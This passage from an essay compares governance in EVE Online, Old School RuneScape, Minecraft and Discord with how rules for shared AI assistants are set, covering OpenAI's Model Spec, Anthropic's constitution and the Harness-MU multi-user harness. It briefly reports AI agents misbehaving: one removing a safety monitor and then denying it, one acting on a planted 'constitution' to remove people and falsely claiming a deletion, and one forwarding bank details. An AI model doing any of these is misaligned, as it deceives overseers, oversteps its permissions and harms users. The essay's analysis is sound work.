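CCP had also conceded little. The shop stayed open, and the minutes didn't appear until September because both sides had to approve the wording (*CSM Special Summit*, CCP Xhagen, 2011). Rock Paper Shotgun's *Eve's CSM Fight Back, And Some Thoughts* observed that little seemed to have come of the summit. By then Gianturco, the council's chair, was telling his alliance to "get your gasoline ready". He thought CCP was neglecting spaceships in favour of its other projects.

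On 5 October CCP announced that all of *EVE*'s development teams would return to working on spaceships. Pétursson apologised and admitted he had ignored "red flags" raised by people in the company and the community, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *CCP CEO Says A Big Sorry*. He promised to keep paid items mostly decorative, though Kotaku's Owen Good quotes his condition, "Unless the MMO business changes radically".

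CCP had lost about 8 percent of its subscribers in the revolt, and it laid off a fifth of its 600 staff. The order of events suggests that lost income influenced CCP more than the council's arguments did, though the two are hard to separate because council members led alliances that could organise further cancellations. CCP was also paying for two unfinished games, so it might have had to cut back anyway. Pétursson's apology is better evidence about early warning, because the warnings CCP received failed when nobody could make him listen.

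### Koster's horse

In *Horses and the user-governed world*, Koster compares an operator to a man who rents out a horse he can't afford to feed. The renter's payments keep the horse alive, so the renter can threaten to let it starve. The owner can threaten to stop the renter from riding it, or even to shoot it. Carrying out either side's threat would destroy the horse they are arguing over. But the owner can usually find another renter, so Koster sees no good reason for operators to share power.

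CCP relied on income from *EVE* alone to support its staff and two unfinished games, so it couldn't close *EVE*. It also had few new customers. Expansions normally brought players in, but activity fell after Incarna. The existing customers already belonged to large organisations whose leaders could tell them what to do.

This makes it hard to say whether the alliances were good or bad for the council. They could capture it by crowding out players who belonged to no alliance. But a council of unaffiliated players would have represented people who were much harder to organise, so CCP would have had less to fear from ignoring it.

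### The council in 2025 and 2026

The council kept its access after the crisis. By 2012 CCP was consulting it on "practically everything", according to Engadget's *EVE Online's seventh CSM results are in* (2012). In *CSM 20* (CCP Games, 2025), CCP credits members with helping it choose dozens of small improvements and shape two major updates. CCP picked those examples, and outsiders can't check them against the confidential discussions or know what CCP would have done without the advice. wilhelm2451 disagrees, saying the company has long ignored representatives of the territorial alliances and "does what it feels like". That account isn't neutral either, because wilhelm2451's alliance dislikes some of CCP's recent changes.

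CCP has also gained more control over who sits on the council, because it now picks two members itself. In a forum post about an earlier election, *CSM 15*, it had said that members should always be elected by "players and players alone". CCP can use its picks to fill gaps in expertise, and in 2026 one was a specialist in the game's economy. It can also pick people who already agree with it, which wilhelm2451 suspects it does.

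Turnout is the main evidence of whether players accept the council, and it varies widely. Players cast 59,109 votes in 2012, the record according to The Nosy Gamer (2021), but only about 22,400 in the eleventh election, based on the daily counts in CCP Games' *CSM 11 Election Results*. The 2025 total of 49,870 was the second highest ever, according to CCP Games' *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025), but the total fell by a third the following year. High turnout may mean that players trust the council, or only that the alliances campaigned well. Players can also vote for a representative and still resent CCP's decisions.

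### Old School RuneScape's polls

Jagex's polls come closer to the sign-off Koster wanted. The company launched *Old School RuneScape* in 2013 after nearly 450,000 people voted for a return to the 2007 version. Many of them disliked Jagex's changes to the main game, whose combat it had overhauled in 2012, so they had good reason to want a say in changes to this one.

Only paying members can vote, and their characters need a total level of at least 300 across all skills, which is easy for a regular player but keeps out brand-new accounts. Members vote yes or no on each proposal or skip it, and skips don't count. A proposal needed 75 percent of the votes to pass until Jagex lowered the threshold to 70 percent in 2022.

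Proposals for new skills show how much the threshold matters. A skill is a large addition that takes players hundreds of hours to master. Voters turned down a skill called Sailing in 2015. In 2019 they turned down Warding, a skill for making magical clothing, although about 66 percent supported it. That share would have narrowly failed even under LambdaMOO's two-to-one rule. Sailing came back in 2023 and got about 72 percent.

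In that proportion, 100,000 votes would be 72,000 for Sailing and 28,000 against. The 75 percent rule required three votes in favour for each vote against, so Sailing would have needed 84,000 supporters and failed by 12,000. The 70 percent rule required only two and a third, so 65,334 supporters would have been enough, and the same votes would have passed it with 6,666 to spare. Jagex added Sailing to the game in November 2025.

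Both thresholds favour leaving the game as it is. That is defensible, because a bad skill is hard to remove once people have spent months on it, and these players had chosen an old game on purpose. But people who might have joined for the new skill and people who quit because nothing changed have no vote. Voters may also reject changes that wouldn't affect them. Players who enjoy fighting each other have long complained of "spite voting" by people who never fight and don't want them to have anything new.

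Jagex has responded by making some changes to combat between players without a poll. It also exempts bug fixes, holiday events and what it calls integrity changes, such as weakening an overpowered weapon, the toxic blowpipe, in 2021. When it held a Pride event in 2017, some players protested in the game and complained that nobody had polled them. Players don't vote on prices either. In January 2025 Jagex surveyed players about possible new kinds of membership, including one with advertisements. It dropped the idea after players protested and cancelled subscriptions, much as *EVE*'s players had done.

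Within their limits, the polls are stronger evidence of player influence than anything CCP has published about its council. Jagex had designed Warding and wanted to build it, but didn't after it failed a poll. The polls are weaker evidence that players accepted the results. The Sailing poll recorded how many players wanted the change, but not whether the 28 percent who voted against it think the result was fair.

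A high threshold also protects a minority only if it is large enough to block the vote. If Marta required 70 or 75 percent approval for posts on the birdwatchers' page, five of the six members would have to agree. Suppose she asked whether to publish the exact nest site now or post nothing. Given the utilities in the earlier table, only Dilip would vote no, and the post would pass by five votes to one. Posting only the area, or posting the site later, would also beat posting nothing by five to one, so the result would depend on which question Marta asked first.

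## What makes self-governed Minecraft and Discord communities last?

In most Minecraft and Discord communities, one person owns the server and runs it without an elected council or member polls. Anyone who dislikes the owner's decisions can leave, which gives the owner a reason to treat members well, though probably a weaker one once they have friends and years of history on the server. Research on thousands of online communities has found that larger and more active ones tend to have more rules, but it hasn't established that the rules keep people there.

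### How few servers keep their players

For *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, Frey and Sumner (2018) contacted about 370,000 Minecraft servers several times a day between November 2014 and November 2016. They recorded who was online and which plugins each server had installed. They excluded about 220,000 servers that were disconnected, 70,000 that didn't last a month and 75,000 that didn't report enough about their rules. They also excluded professional servers, which exist to make money, and heavily modified ones, leaving 5,216 servers.

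They measured a server's success by the size of its core group, the players who came back at least once a week for four weeks in a row. They compared the core group in each server's best month with the number of players the administrator allowed online at once, a rough guide to how large a community the administrator wanted. Four regulars would be a success on a server meant for four people and a failure on one meant for 100.

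Most servers failed by this measure. The median server allowed six players at once, lasted eight weeks and had a core group of one, presumably the administrator. Only 35 percent ever had a core group of more than one person, and fewer than 5 percent had a core group of more than four. Anything the study found about big, successful servers therefore depends on at most about 260 of them.

### Why ten players may need a rule that three don't

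Frey and Sumner drew on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Ostrom was especially interested in common-pool resources, which are hard to stop people from using and where one person's use leaves less for others. It is also hard to keep people from using a public good, but one person's use doesn't reduce it, so the difficulty is getting anybody to pay for it.

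A Minecraft server presents both problems. Its memory and processing power are common-pool resources, and hosting guides recommend about another gigabyte of memory for each extra player. Administrators usually pay the bill, which can be $10 a month for a small server and hundreds of dollars for a popular one, while most players pay nothing. Vandalism works like pollution, because it takes the vandal almost no effort and spoils the server for everyone.

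Suppose ten players share a server, and each is thinking of building a large animal farm. A farm gives its owner 5 points of enjoyment, but the animals slow the game down, which takes 1 point from every player, including the owner. Each player therefore gains 4 points by building a farm. But once all ten have built one, each has gained 5 points and lost 10. They would all be better off with a plugin that limited the number of animals. With only three players, each would gain 5 points and lose 3, so they could all keep their farms and wouldn't need the plugin.

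Ostrom and others observed that lasting institutions tend to combine several kinds of rules because they face several kinds of problems. A more cynical theory is that rules accumulate by accident or because the people in charge want more power. Both theories predict more rules on bigger servers, but only Ostrom's gives a reason to expect the rules to be associated with success.

Frey and Sumner tested this by counting the plugins that helped govern each server. They also measured the rules' scope, or how many of three problems the plugins addressed: bad behaviour, strain on the computer, and shared goods inside the game, such as crops and chests. Neither measure by itself reliably predicted the size of the core group, but both were more strongly associated with a larger core group on servers that were meant to be larger. When Frey and Sumner put all their measures into one model, this pattern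 held for the number of plugins but not for scope. Plugins that managed the computer's capacity were also associated with success on larger servers, as the farm example would suggest.

Frey and Sumner's findings about administrators' power are less clear. Larger servers had more plugins that increased the administrator's control, such as one for secretly searching players' belongings, but these plugins didn't predict a larger core group on servers of any size. Frey and Sumner still argue that communities benefit from a strong administrator, because players could easily have gone elsewhere and so must prefer having one. But players might put up with a powerful administrator because they like the other people on the server.

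### Did the rules keep the players?

Frey and Sumner think the rules contributed to success, since a server that kept slowing down or being vandalized would struggle to keep a large core group. They acknowledge that success could also lead to more rules, because the administrator of a popular server has more problems to deal with and so more reason to install plugins. A charismatic administrator might also both attract players and take more care over the rules, in which case the rules might have contributed little. Researchers would have to assign rules to servers at random to separate these explanations.

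The sample also favoured ambitious administrators, because only about a tenth of servers published their plugin lists, often to attract players. The smallest servers may have needed few plugins because many of their players probably knew each other in person and could settle an argument at school or over dinner.

*Governing online goods* (Frey, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in a comparison of 9,855 Minecraft servers, 67,462 Reddit communities and 45 private *World of Warcraft* servers, which fans run without the game company's permission. The median Minecraft server had seven governance plugins, the median Reddit community had seven written rules, and the median *World of Warcraft* server had 81. Older, larger and more active communities generally had more rules, but age, size and activity explained only 7 to 17 percent of the variation, depending on the model.

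About 84 percent of the written rules set out what members should or must do without naming a penalty, such as "Never share your account information." A rule that threatens a ban for cheating software falls outside this group. The proportions looked similar on all three platforms, but the evidence from Minecraft is thin. Players there write rules on signs inside the game, and the researchers found only 83 rules when they sorted more than 10,000 lines of sign text by hand.

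Frey, Zhong and colleagues take no position on whether rules help communities grow or growth produces rules. But they warn new communities against copying the whole rulebook of a large one, which could burden them more than it helps. A new community might do better to copy the rules that the large one had when it was small.

Communities also adopt rules for reasons unrelated to any problem among their members. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 40 leaders of Reddit communities, fan wikis and independently run social media servers. The leaders used rules to deal with bad behaviour, but also to look legitimate and to set their community apart from similar ones. If bigger communities care more about how outsiders see them, they could have more rules even if the rules did nothing to keep members.

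### Who can overrule whom on Discord

Discord has several layers of authority. The company sets terms for everybody, including a minimum age of 13, and can close an account or a whole server. The server's owner, normally the person who created it, comes next. The owner can change any setting or delete the server, and nobody else on it can remove them. Owners give members some of their powers through roles, which might let one member delete messages and another also mute or ban people. The moderators who hold these roles are mostly volunteers, and the owner can take the roles back at any time.

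Bots do much of the routine work. Discord's AutoMod can filter messages, and nearly a third of servers use bots from other developers, according to *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools* (Doan and Seering, 2025). But moderators can't see what members say in private channels they have no access to, or in direct messages outside the server (*From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, 2025). Someone banned for harassment may therefore be able to continue by direct message, where only the victim or Discord can stop it.

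Ordinary members have no formal power over the people who run these communities. In *Effective Voice* (2020), Frey and Schneider point out that online platforms don't give users a way to vote a moderator out, which they call "implicit feudalism". According to *Governing for Free* (2022), moderators often prefer a clear hierarchy because they want to avoid conflict and chaos. On a public site like Reddit, they also have to worry that outsiders will vote or that people will pick the worst option as a joke.

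### How moderators earn trust

For *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025), Yoon, Zhang and Seering interviewed 11 moderators aged 13 to 17 and two young adults who mentored them. All the teenagers helped run at least one server with more than 1,000 members, and some servers had about 200,000. The teenagers thought moderators had to earn respect by taking part, for example by playing the game the server was about. They disliked moderators who gave orders from above or applied the rules without using judgement.

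Three-quarters of those interviewed had moderated a server officially backed by a business, such as a game studio. The backing brought in members, because a studio could offer free items in its game, but it also gave the studio influence over people it didn't pay. On one server, the developers talked only to the most senior moderators, so the others weren't ready when a major update came out. The moderator who described this didn't feel entitled to ask the developers for anything. Several of the teenagers also struggled to limit the time they spent moderating, and some had faced harassment.

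Moderators of NoSleep, a Reddit forum for horror stories, instead emphasised strict, consistent enforcement. In *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016), they gave it much of the credit for the forum's ability to absorb a flood of newcomers. Both accounts may be right, since regulars know when a moderator is making a sensible exception and newcomers don't. But both studies chose people from communities that had already succeeded, and Discord's staff had even vetted the teenagers for a mentoring programme. Moderators of failed communities might have described the same methods.

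### ApoloBot

Moderators usually deal with abuse by removing messages or people. For *Addressing Interpersonal Harm in Online Gaming Communities* (2023), Xiao, Jhaver and Salehi interviewed 23 people from *Overwatch* gaming communities, including victims, offenders and moderators. They found that removal did little to support victims and led offenders to think about their punishment instead of the harm they had done. They also looked at an alternative, restorative justice, in which the people involved talk about the harm and try to repair it.

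Doan and Seering built a Discord bot, ApoloBot, to try a small part of this idea. A moderator mutes the offender and tells the bot who the victim is, and the bot opens separate private conversations with the victim and the offender. The victim can ask for an apology, and the offender can write one, which the moderator checks before the victim sees it. If the victim accepts it, the moderator can end the mute early. If anyone refuses or runs out of time, the mute continues.

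Doan and Seering interviewed 16 moderators about the idea. Six of them installed ApoloBot for four weeks, but only two found an occasion to use it. One, who ran a gaming server with fewer than 500 members, said that people who apologised went back to treating each other normally, but that people usually stayed hostile after an ordinary mute. On another server, members wrongly believed that the bot was collecting everything they wrote, and many still opposed it after the moderators corrected them. Two users are too few to show whether ApoloBot prevents further abuse, and Doan and Seering didn't interview any victims or offenders.

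The moderators expected the bot to work best on medium-sized servers where members knew one another slightly. Close friends can make up without a bot, and strangers may see no reason to apologise. One moderator of a server for a competitive game thought its members wouldn't bother. Quarrels can be harder to settle when members can easily leave, because someone who can join another server the same evening loses little by staying muted.

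### Does easy exit restrain owners?

Frey and Sumner, like Frey, Keegan and Krafft, think competition for players restrains Minecraft's administrators. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a world in which competition for subjects gave even selfish rulers a reason to govern kindly. Public lists help Minecraft players find another server, and their player IDs work across servers, which helps them keep in touch with friends.

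This competition works only if players choose servers partly by how administrators run them. Zhong and Frey (2020) offer some evidence that they do in *Institutional Similarity Drives Cultural Similarity among Online Communities*. They followed 1,097 Minecraft servers for five months in 2016. They treated two servers as culturally similar if many players visited both in the same month, and as institutionally similar if both had similar numbers of a given kind of plugin.

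Pairs of servers with similar numbers of plugins for administrators but few players in common were about 15 percentage points more likely than chance to share many players a month later. The reverse sequence, in which pairs shared many players before having similar numbers of these plugins, was only about 7 points more likely than chance, and that difference could have been a fluke. Zhong and Frey found much the same pattern for plugins that spread information, but no effect for chat or trade plugins.

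Server size might explain part of this result. Two large servers are each likely to have many plugins and many visitors who could overlap. Zhong and Frey couldn't adjust for that. They also say they settled on their hypotheses partly after seeing the results. Even if players look for familiar rules, this wouldn't show that administrators treat players better in order to keep them.

Players who leave may simply move to places they like. *What's in a Niche?* (2024) found that Reddit users tend to move towards smaller, friendlier and more specialised communities. The 16 American teenagers interviewed for *Teen Vigilance* (Koung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) protected themselves partly by being choosy about which Discord servers they joined. This choice benefits people, but the owner of an unpleasant server can carry on as before with whoever remains.

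The threat of members leaving also restrains an owner only if the owner cares about losing them. A company that charges a monthly fee does, but an amateur who pays for a Minecraft server might save money if half the players left. The threat does little to protect one unpopular member, because an owner who bans someone unfairly loses almost nothing if the others stay.

### When leaving means losing your friends

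People who return to a server every week for years would lose the most by leaving it. A Minecraft player who changes servers keeps their ID but usually loses their house, belongings and any rank. A Discord member keeps their account and friends list, but not the server's old conversations or the trust that made them a moderator.

Suppose a Discord server has 40 regulars, and the owner starts deleting any criticism. Each regular wants to move to a new server, but only if at least 15 others come too, because a smaller one would be dull. If ten move first, they find the new server almost empty and drift back. The owner can also delete the invitation to the new server and ban whoever posted it. Creating a server is free and takes a minute, but the regulars still need a way to agree on moving together.

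Research on larger platforms suggests that this problem is common. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) reviews earlier studies of people who left Twitter for Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. These people were less active on Mastodon, and few deleted their Twitter accounts. Others scattered across several platforms after leaving Twitter, which made it harder to rebuild their old circles. *Reflecting on 1,000 Social Media Journeys* (2026) notes that existing networks have often delayed mass departures and that many people leave only partly. Forty people who talk every day should find it easier to move together than millions of strangers.

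Reddit risked a mass departure in 2023 when its management cut off six popular third-party apps for reading the site, despite protests from users, some of whom threatened to leave. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) points out that losing even 1 or 2 percent of Reddit's 73 million daily users could have led others to follow.

Friendship can make it hard for members to leave, but it can also restrain a server's owner. *Trust and Friction* (2025) studied the Fediverse, the network of independent servers that includes Mastodon. Administrators had the final say, but some who ran servers for their friends consulted them informally because ignoring them would have damaged the friendships. An owner whose members are strangers risks less by ignoring them.

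Hirschman thought loyalty would lead people to speak up before they left. Frey and Schneider argue that most online communities let members complain but don't oblige anyone to act on the complaint. They call this "affective voice", and contrast it with "effective voice", such as a binding vote. They suggest that platforms could let members elect and remove administrators, or require communities that reach a certain size to hold a referendum on how they are governed.

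Members might not use such powers. Facebook let its users vote on its policies in 2009 and promised to treat the result as binding if 30 percent of active users took part. That required 60 million people, and only about 600,000 voted. On the Discord server with 40 regulars, 12 votes would meet the same threshold.

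## Who sets and changes the rules of a shared assistant?

Marta's position is much like that of a Discord server owner. She administers the birdwatchers' assistant, but the provider trained the model, wrote rules for its behaviour and can replace it. A provider enforces its rules more by training the model than by closing accounts, so many of them work only as far as the model has learned to follow them.

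### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, gives every instruction a level of authority. Higher levels override lower ones:

1. Root rules come only from OpenAI, and nobody else can change them.
2. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
3. Developer instructions come from whoever builds an application on the model.
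4. User instructions come from the people who use the application.
5. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can override. A request to talk like a pirate, for example, overrides the guideline against swearing.

Web pages, quoted documents and tool results have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. This rule would help against planted documents like the "constitution" that led Ash to remove people from its server. But a user can delegate authority to a document, and the researcher who planted that one would have counted as a user.

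OpenAI reorganised its rules in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

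OpenAI wants its models to obey a chain of command because, as *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it, benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one that models should pursue on their own. The new text, which Mowshowitz quotes, also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The birdwatchers' assistant could therefore tell Owen that crowds might disturb the bee-eaters, but it shouldn't assume that he would agree with Dilip if he thought about it longer. It should respect the user's decision, though this advice is unclear when two users decide differently.

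OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to be "less competitive in an open market". Frey and colleagues made the same argument about Minecraft servers, and it has the same weakness here. An employee can't easily switch to another assistant if the employer chose this one, and Marta isn't competing for customers.

### What happens when Owen contradicts Dilip

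On Monday Dilip tells the assistant not to publish the nest site, and on Tuesday Owen tells it to go ahead. The chain of command ranks roles rather than people, and both men's messages have the user role. Under OpenAI's rule, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level if the two contradict each other. This makes sense when one person changes their mind. Applied literally to two people, it lets Owen override Dilip by speaking last, and Dilip could reverse that by repeating his instruction on Wednesday.

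An assistant also has to consider the intent behind its instructions, so it might notice that Dilip hasn't changed his mind and ask the group what to do. That would be a good response, but it depends on the assistant's judgement.

Dilip's request can also stop having any effect without anyone contradicting him. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software keeps the newest and most relevant material and cuts the rest. OpenAI notes that users may not know which parts are still available to the model. If the software cut Dilip's request, the assistant would treat Owen's as the only one.

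Marta can settle the matter by building the group a custom version of ChatGPT. This gives her the developer role, so her instruction to withhold nest sites overrides both men's messages. However, the other members may never see that instruction, whereas players on LambdaMOO could read the petition behind a rule.

In October, OpenAI moved its rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, where nobody could override it, to the user level, where a user can. Mowshowitz disliked the change but relayed an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. That may be right for a person working alone, but the change matters more in a group, because Owen could waive a safeguard that protects Dilip unless Marta's instructions prevent it.

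Anthropic's rulebook for its Claude models, which the company calls a constitution, emphasises character and virtue more than rules of action, as Mowshowitz points out. The version published in January 2026 sets out three main layers of authority: Anthropic, the operator who deploys Claude, and users. The ranking isn't strict, and operators can't remove certain protections for users. When there are several users, the constitution lets the operator tell Claude how to prioritise them and what authority each has, so one user might control a project's design and another its resources.

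Marta could use this to give Dilip the final say on nest sites and Ines the final say on spending. It wouldn't help her judge whether Dilip deserves that power. If she gives nobody special authority, Owen and Dilip are equals again and Claude has to use its judgement.

### New rules for memory

The October update also added a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and files. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes several rules that would help with problems shared assistants have already had.

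A model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user asks it to. In the hospital example, this rule might have stopped the agent from applying one person's definition of "last year" to everyone. A model should not say it has deleted something when it doesn't know that it has, which was one of Ash's mistakes. It should also consider who will read what it writes. In OpenAI's example, if a woman who has told the model she is pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, the draft must not mention her pregnancy. Jarvis made a much worse disclosure when it forwarded its owner's bank details.

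A model should check its assumptions before taking expensive or sensitive actions. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying one whose bank details have changed. An agent shared by a group must also ask the right person, which the agent Ash failed to do before resetting its email.

Models don't always follow these written rules. When OpenAI tested its models' compliance with the rulebook, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. Ordinary users might see fewer failures, because the test prompts may be harder than everyday requests. But the tests covered only text, and OpenAI had not yet extended them to agents that take actions, whose mistakes can be harder to undo.

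KIberblick suggests that teams test the new rules by asking the model why it personalised an answer, since the model is supposed to explain its reasons completely and correctly. This is worth trying, but it does not replace a log kept by the software. Constantin reports that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Harness-MU

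Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, tried to move the rules for several users out of the model and into the software around it. Such software is called a harness. Theirs has four parts:

1. The Gatekeeper runs before the model does. It is ordinary code that looks up each user's authority and which secrets that person may see.
2. The Mediator plans a response for each user. Suppose one person with high authority wants a letter to end "Yours sincerely", a junior colleague wants "Best regards", and another junior colleague wants three bullet points. The Mediator follows the first request, sets aside the second and accepts the third, because bullet points don't conflict with the ending.
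3. The Workers are separate runs of the model, one for each user. A Worker receives its own user's conversation, the shared information and the Mediator's plan. An attacker therefore can't slip instructions into somebody else's conversation.
4. The ComplianceChecker is also ordinary code. It searches each reply for secrets that the recipient may not see and replaces any offending reply with a fixed refusal. It can also check mechanical requirements, such as a letter's ending, and send the reply back for correction.

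Fan and colleagues tested the harness on Muses-Bench, the benchmark for assistants with several users, and compared it with a single model handling all users' messages. The table gives the benchmark's privacy and utility scores as percentages.

| Model | Privacy, single model | Privacy, Workers before the final check | Privacy, full harness | Utility, single model | Utility, full harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
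| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 | 93.2 | 100 | 59.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 71.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 93.9 | 100 | 69.7 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

Separating the users barely changed how often the models leaked. The models' inputs presumably still contained the secrets, and a Worker that knows a secret can be talked into revealing it. The final check accounts for essentially all of the improvement in privacy. Separating the users and using a plan to tell each Worker whether its user was authorised seems to have made the models much more willing to help authorised users. The table can't show which of the two mattered more.

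The perfect privacy scores are less impressive than they look, because the ComplianceChecker blocks replies containing the same strings of text that the benchmark counts as leaks. If Marta protected the words "Mill Lane sandpit", the assistant could still tell Owen about "the old pit behind the mill". Fan and colleagues acknowledge that disguised wording could get past the check, and suggest adding methods that track where information goes.

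The fixed refusal also reveals that a list of authorised people exists, although workers are instructed not to mention it. The ComplianceChecker tells the user that they don't appear to be on "the authorized list", so Owen would learn that there was a secret and that somebody else knew it.

When instructions conflicted, the harness raised every model's accuracy on requests from the people with the most authority. Accuracy rose from 87 to 97 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 31 to 78 percent for GPT-4.1 nano. In the same cases, the average across all users stayed between 14 and 18 percent, because enforcing the hierarchy often meant rejecting other users' requests.

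### Why the harness can't settle a dispute between equals

The mathematics behind Harness-MU shows what it would do with the birdwatchers. Each user *k* has an authority level αₖ and a set Gₖ of things they insist on. The harness collects the demands of everyone at the highest level:

G* = ⋃ {Gₖ : αₖ = maxⱼ αⱼ}

It permits an action only if the action satisfies every demand in G* and leaks no secrets. Among the permitted actions, it looks for the one with the highest weighted sum of utilities. A user's weight is wₖ = φ(αₖ) / Σⱼ φ(αⱼ), where φ rises with authority.

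Suppose Marta has authority 10, the other five members have 4 each, and φ(α) = α. Marta's weight is then 10/30, or a third, and each other member's is 4/30. If Marta insists on posting the exact site after the chicks have flown, these weights make no difference, because only one of the group's four options satisfies her.

If all six have the same authority, Owen's demand to post the exact site now and Dilip's demand never to post it both go into G*. No action satisfies both, so the harness has no permitted action. Someone would have to give one of the men more authority or persuade one of them to treat his demand as a preference. That decision is political even if it is built into software.

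Harness-MU also prepares a separate reply for each person, which doesn't help when the dispute is over one public page. Fan and colleagues didn't test tools that change things outside the conversation. Their users were simulated, and the same DeepSeek model played the attacker throughout. Two of the four models they protected, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 nano, were small models from 2025.

Running a model for each user is also expensive. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an average case took about 152,000 tokens, compared with 30,000 for a single model, although it finished 11 percent sooner because the Workers ran at the same time. If the birdwatchers' monthly budget covered 100 conversations with a single model, it would cover about 20 with the harness.

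### What members share in different products

A group needs fewer rules if its members share less. The makers of shared assistants have made different choices about this.

OpenAI first tested ChatGPT's group chats in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI shows off rapid shipping pace with group chat pilot*. The chats kept each person's private memory out of the conversation. Each answer counted against the usage limit of the person it answered, so Colin couldn't have used up everybody's allowance. But members could generally remove anyone except the chat's creator, so Colin could have removed Dilip.

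Claude Tag's shared bill works for a team whose employer wants the work done, but the employer has to notice if someone like Colin is wasting money.

ChatGPT's scheduled tasks avoid most of these problems by giving each person a copy. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), recipients of a shared task can change its instructions, connect their own apps and set their own schedule. If Marta shared a weekly summary of sightings, Dilip could leave nests out of his version without affecting Owen's. Each copy also has one owner, so it is clear who should approve an action. But if Marta later corrected a mistake in her version, the other members would presumably have to correct theirs too.

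### When the provider replaces the model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed an older model, GPT-4o. Many people had built their work around GPT-4o or grown attached to its manner, and they protested. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying users.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still have meant hundreds of thousands of people. If the percentage was based on all users, it included free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. Like the players of *Star Wars Galaxies*, people attached to GPT-4o could do little with the notice, because nothing else was quite like what they were losing.

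OpenAI has continued to retire models that few people use. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 in May. OpenAI also removed canvas, a workspace for writing and code, from its newer models, but let paying users keep using it with older models for a limited time. A grace period gives people time to move their work, but it can't preserve a model's manner. Users also can't rebuild a model that its provider keeps private, the way fans of *Star Wars Galaxies* could rebuild the old game.

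A new model can also change how a group's disputes turn out, even if nobody has changed the group's rules. Du found that models favour different options when nobody has specified a rule. If Marta's provider switched models, Dilip might start losing arguments he used to win. Marta could reduce this risk by writing down how the assistant should handle disagreements and testing the new model on some old disputes before the group relies on it.

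### Asking the public

Providers have sometimes asked the public what rules their assistants should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, produced principles that overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as capable. Anthropic kept that model as a research project, but later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models.

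In 2025, OpenAI's collective alignment project asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge models' answers, and compared their preferences with OpenAI's rulebook. The preferences mostly matched the rulebook. Where they didn't, OpenAI revised some passages and rejected or postponed other changes. Constantin reports that when OpenAI published the October 2026 version, it again asked the public where they disagreed.

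These exercises changed some rules, but the companies decided which results to use, so they resemble *EVE Online*'s advisory council more than *Old School RuneScape*'s polls. The exercises also concern how a model should treat people in general, so a survey of 1,000 strangers can't settle what the birdwatchers should do about a sandpit.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for more of these decisions to be made locally. It wants communities to customise their AI systems under "many legitimate centers of oversight", and it distinguishes guidance that people have agreed to from values imposed on them. This distinction is useful when one person is choosing an assistant, but it is harder to apply to a group, because the paper wants both individuals and communities to decide what a system should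 pursue. If five birdwatchers agree to publish nest sites and Dilip does not, the five have consented to the rule but it has been imposed on him.

### Which of the games' tools are available

| Tool | Example from a virtual world | Nearest equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 days before the *Star Wars Galaxies* redesign | None for GPT-4o's first removal, about two weeks for its second |
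| Logs | Minecraft players can look up who broke a wall | A model's own explanation of how it used its context |
| Appeal | LambdaMOO's arbitrators could overturn a colleague's decision | None in Harness-MU, which sends a fixed refusal |
| Votes | *Old School RuneScape*'s players can block an update | Surveys that advise the provider |
| Portable data | Minecraft players keep their ID when they change servers | Independent copies of ChatGPT's scheduled tasks |

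Marta could supply some of what is missing by letting members read a log of what the assistant had stored and who had asked for it, and by putting disputed posts to a vote. Dilip could appeal to two other members if he thought she had applied a rule unfairly. But she can't promise the group that next year's model will interpret those rules the same way, because that depends on the provider.

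## Where does the comparison break down?

Social scientists were debating what games can teach us about the rest of life long before people shared AI assistants. They mostly wanted to learn about economies, epidemics and gangs, but the doubts they raised also apply to lessons about governing shared software.

### Forty copies of the same world

In 2001 the economist Edward Castronova asked *EverQuest* players where they would go to sell an uncommon item quickly. Sellers could advertise only to people in the same area of the game, so everyone gained from trading in one place, wherever it was. The game ran on 40 servers, each a nearly identical copy of the world. On most servers, at least 85 percent of players named the same area, but the area differed between servers. It was East Commons on 27, Greater Faydark on nine and North Freeport on four.

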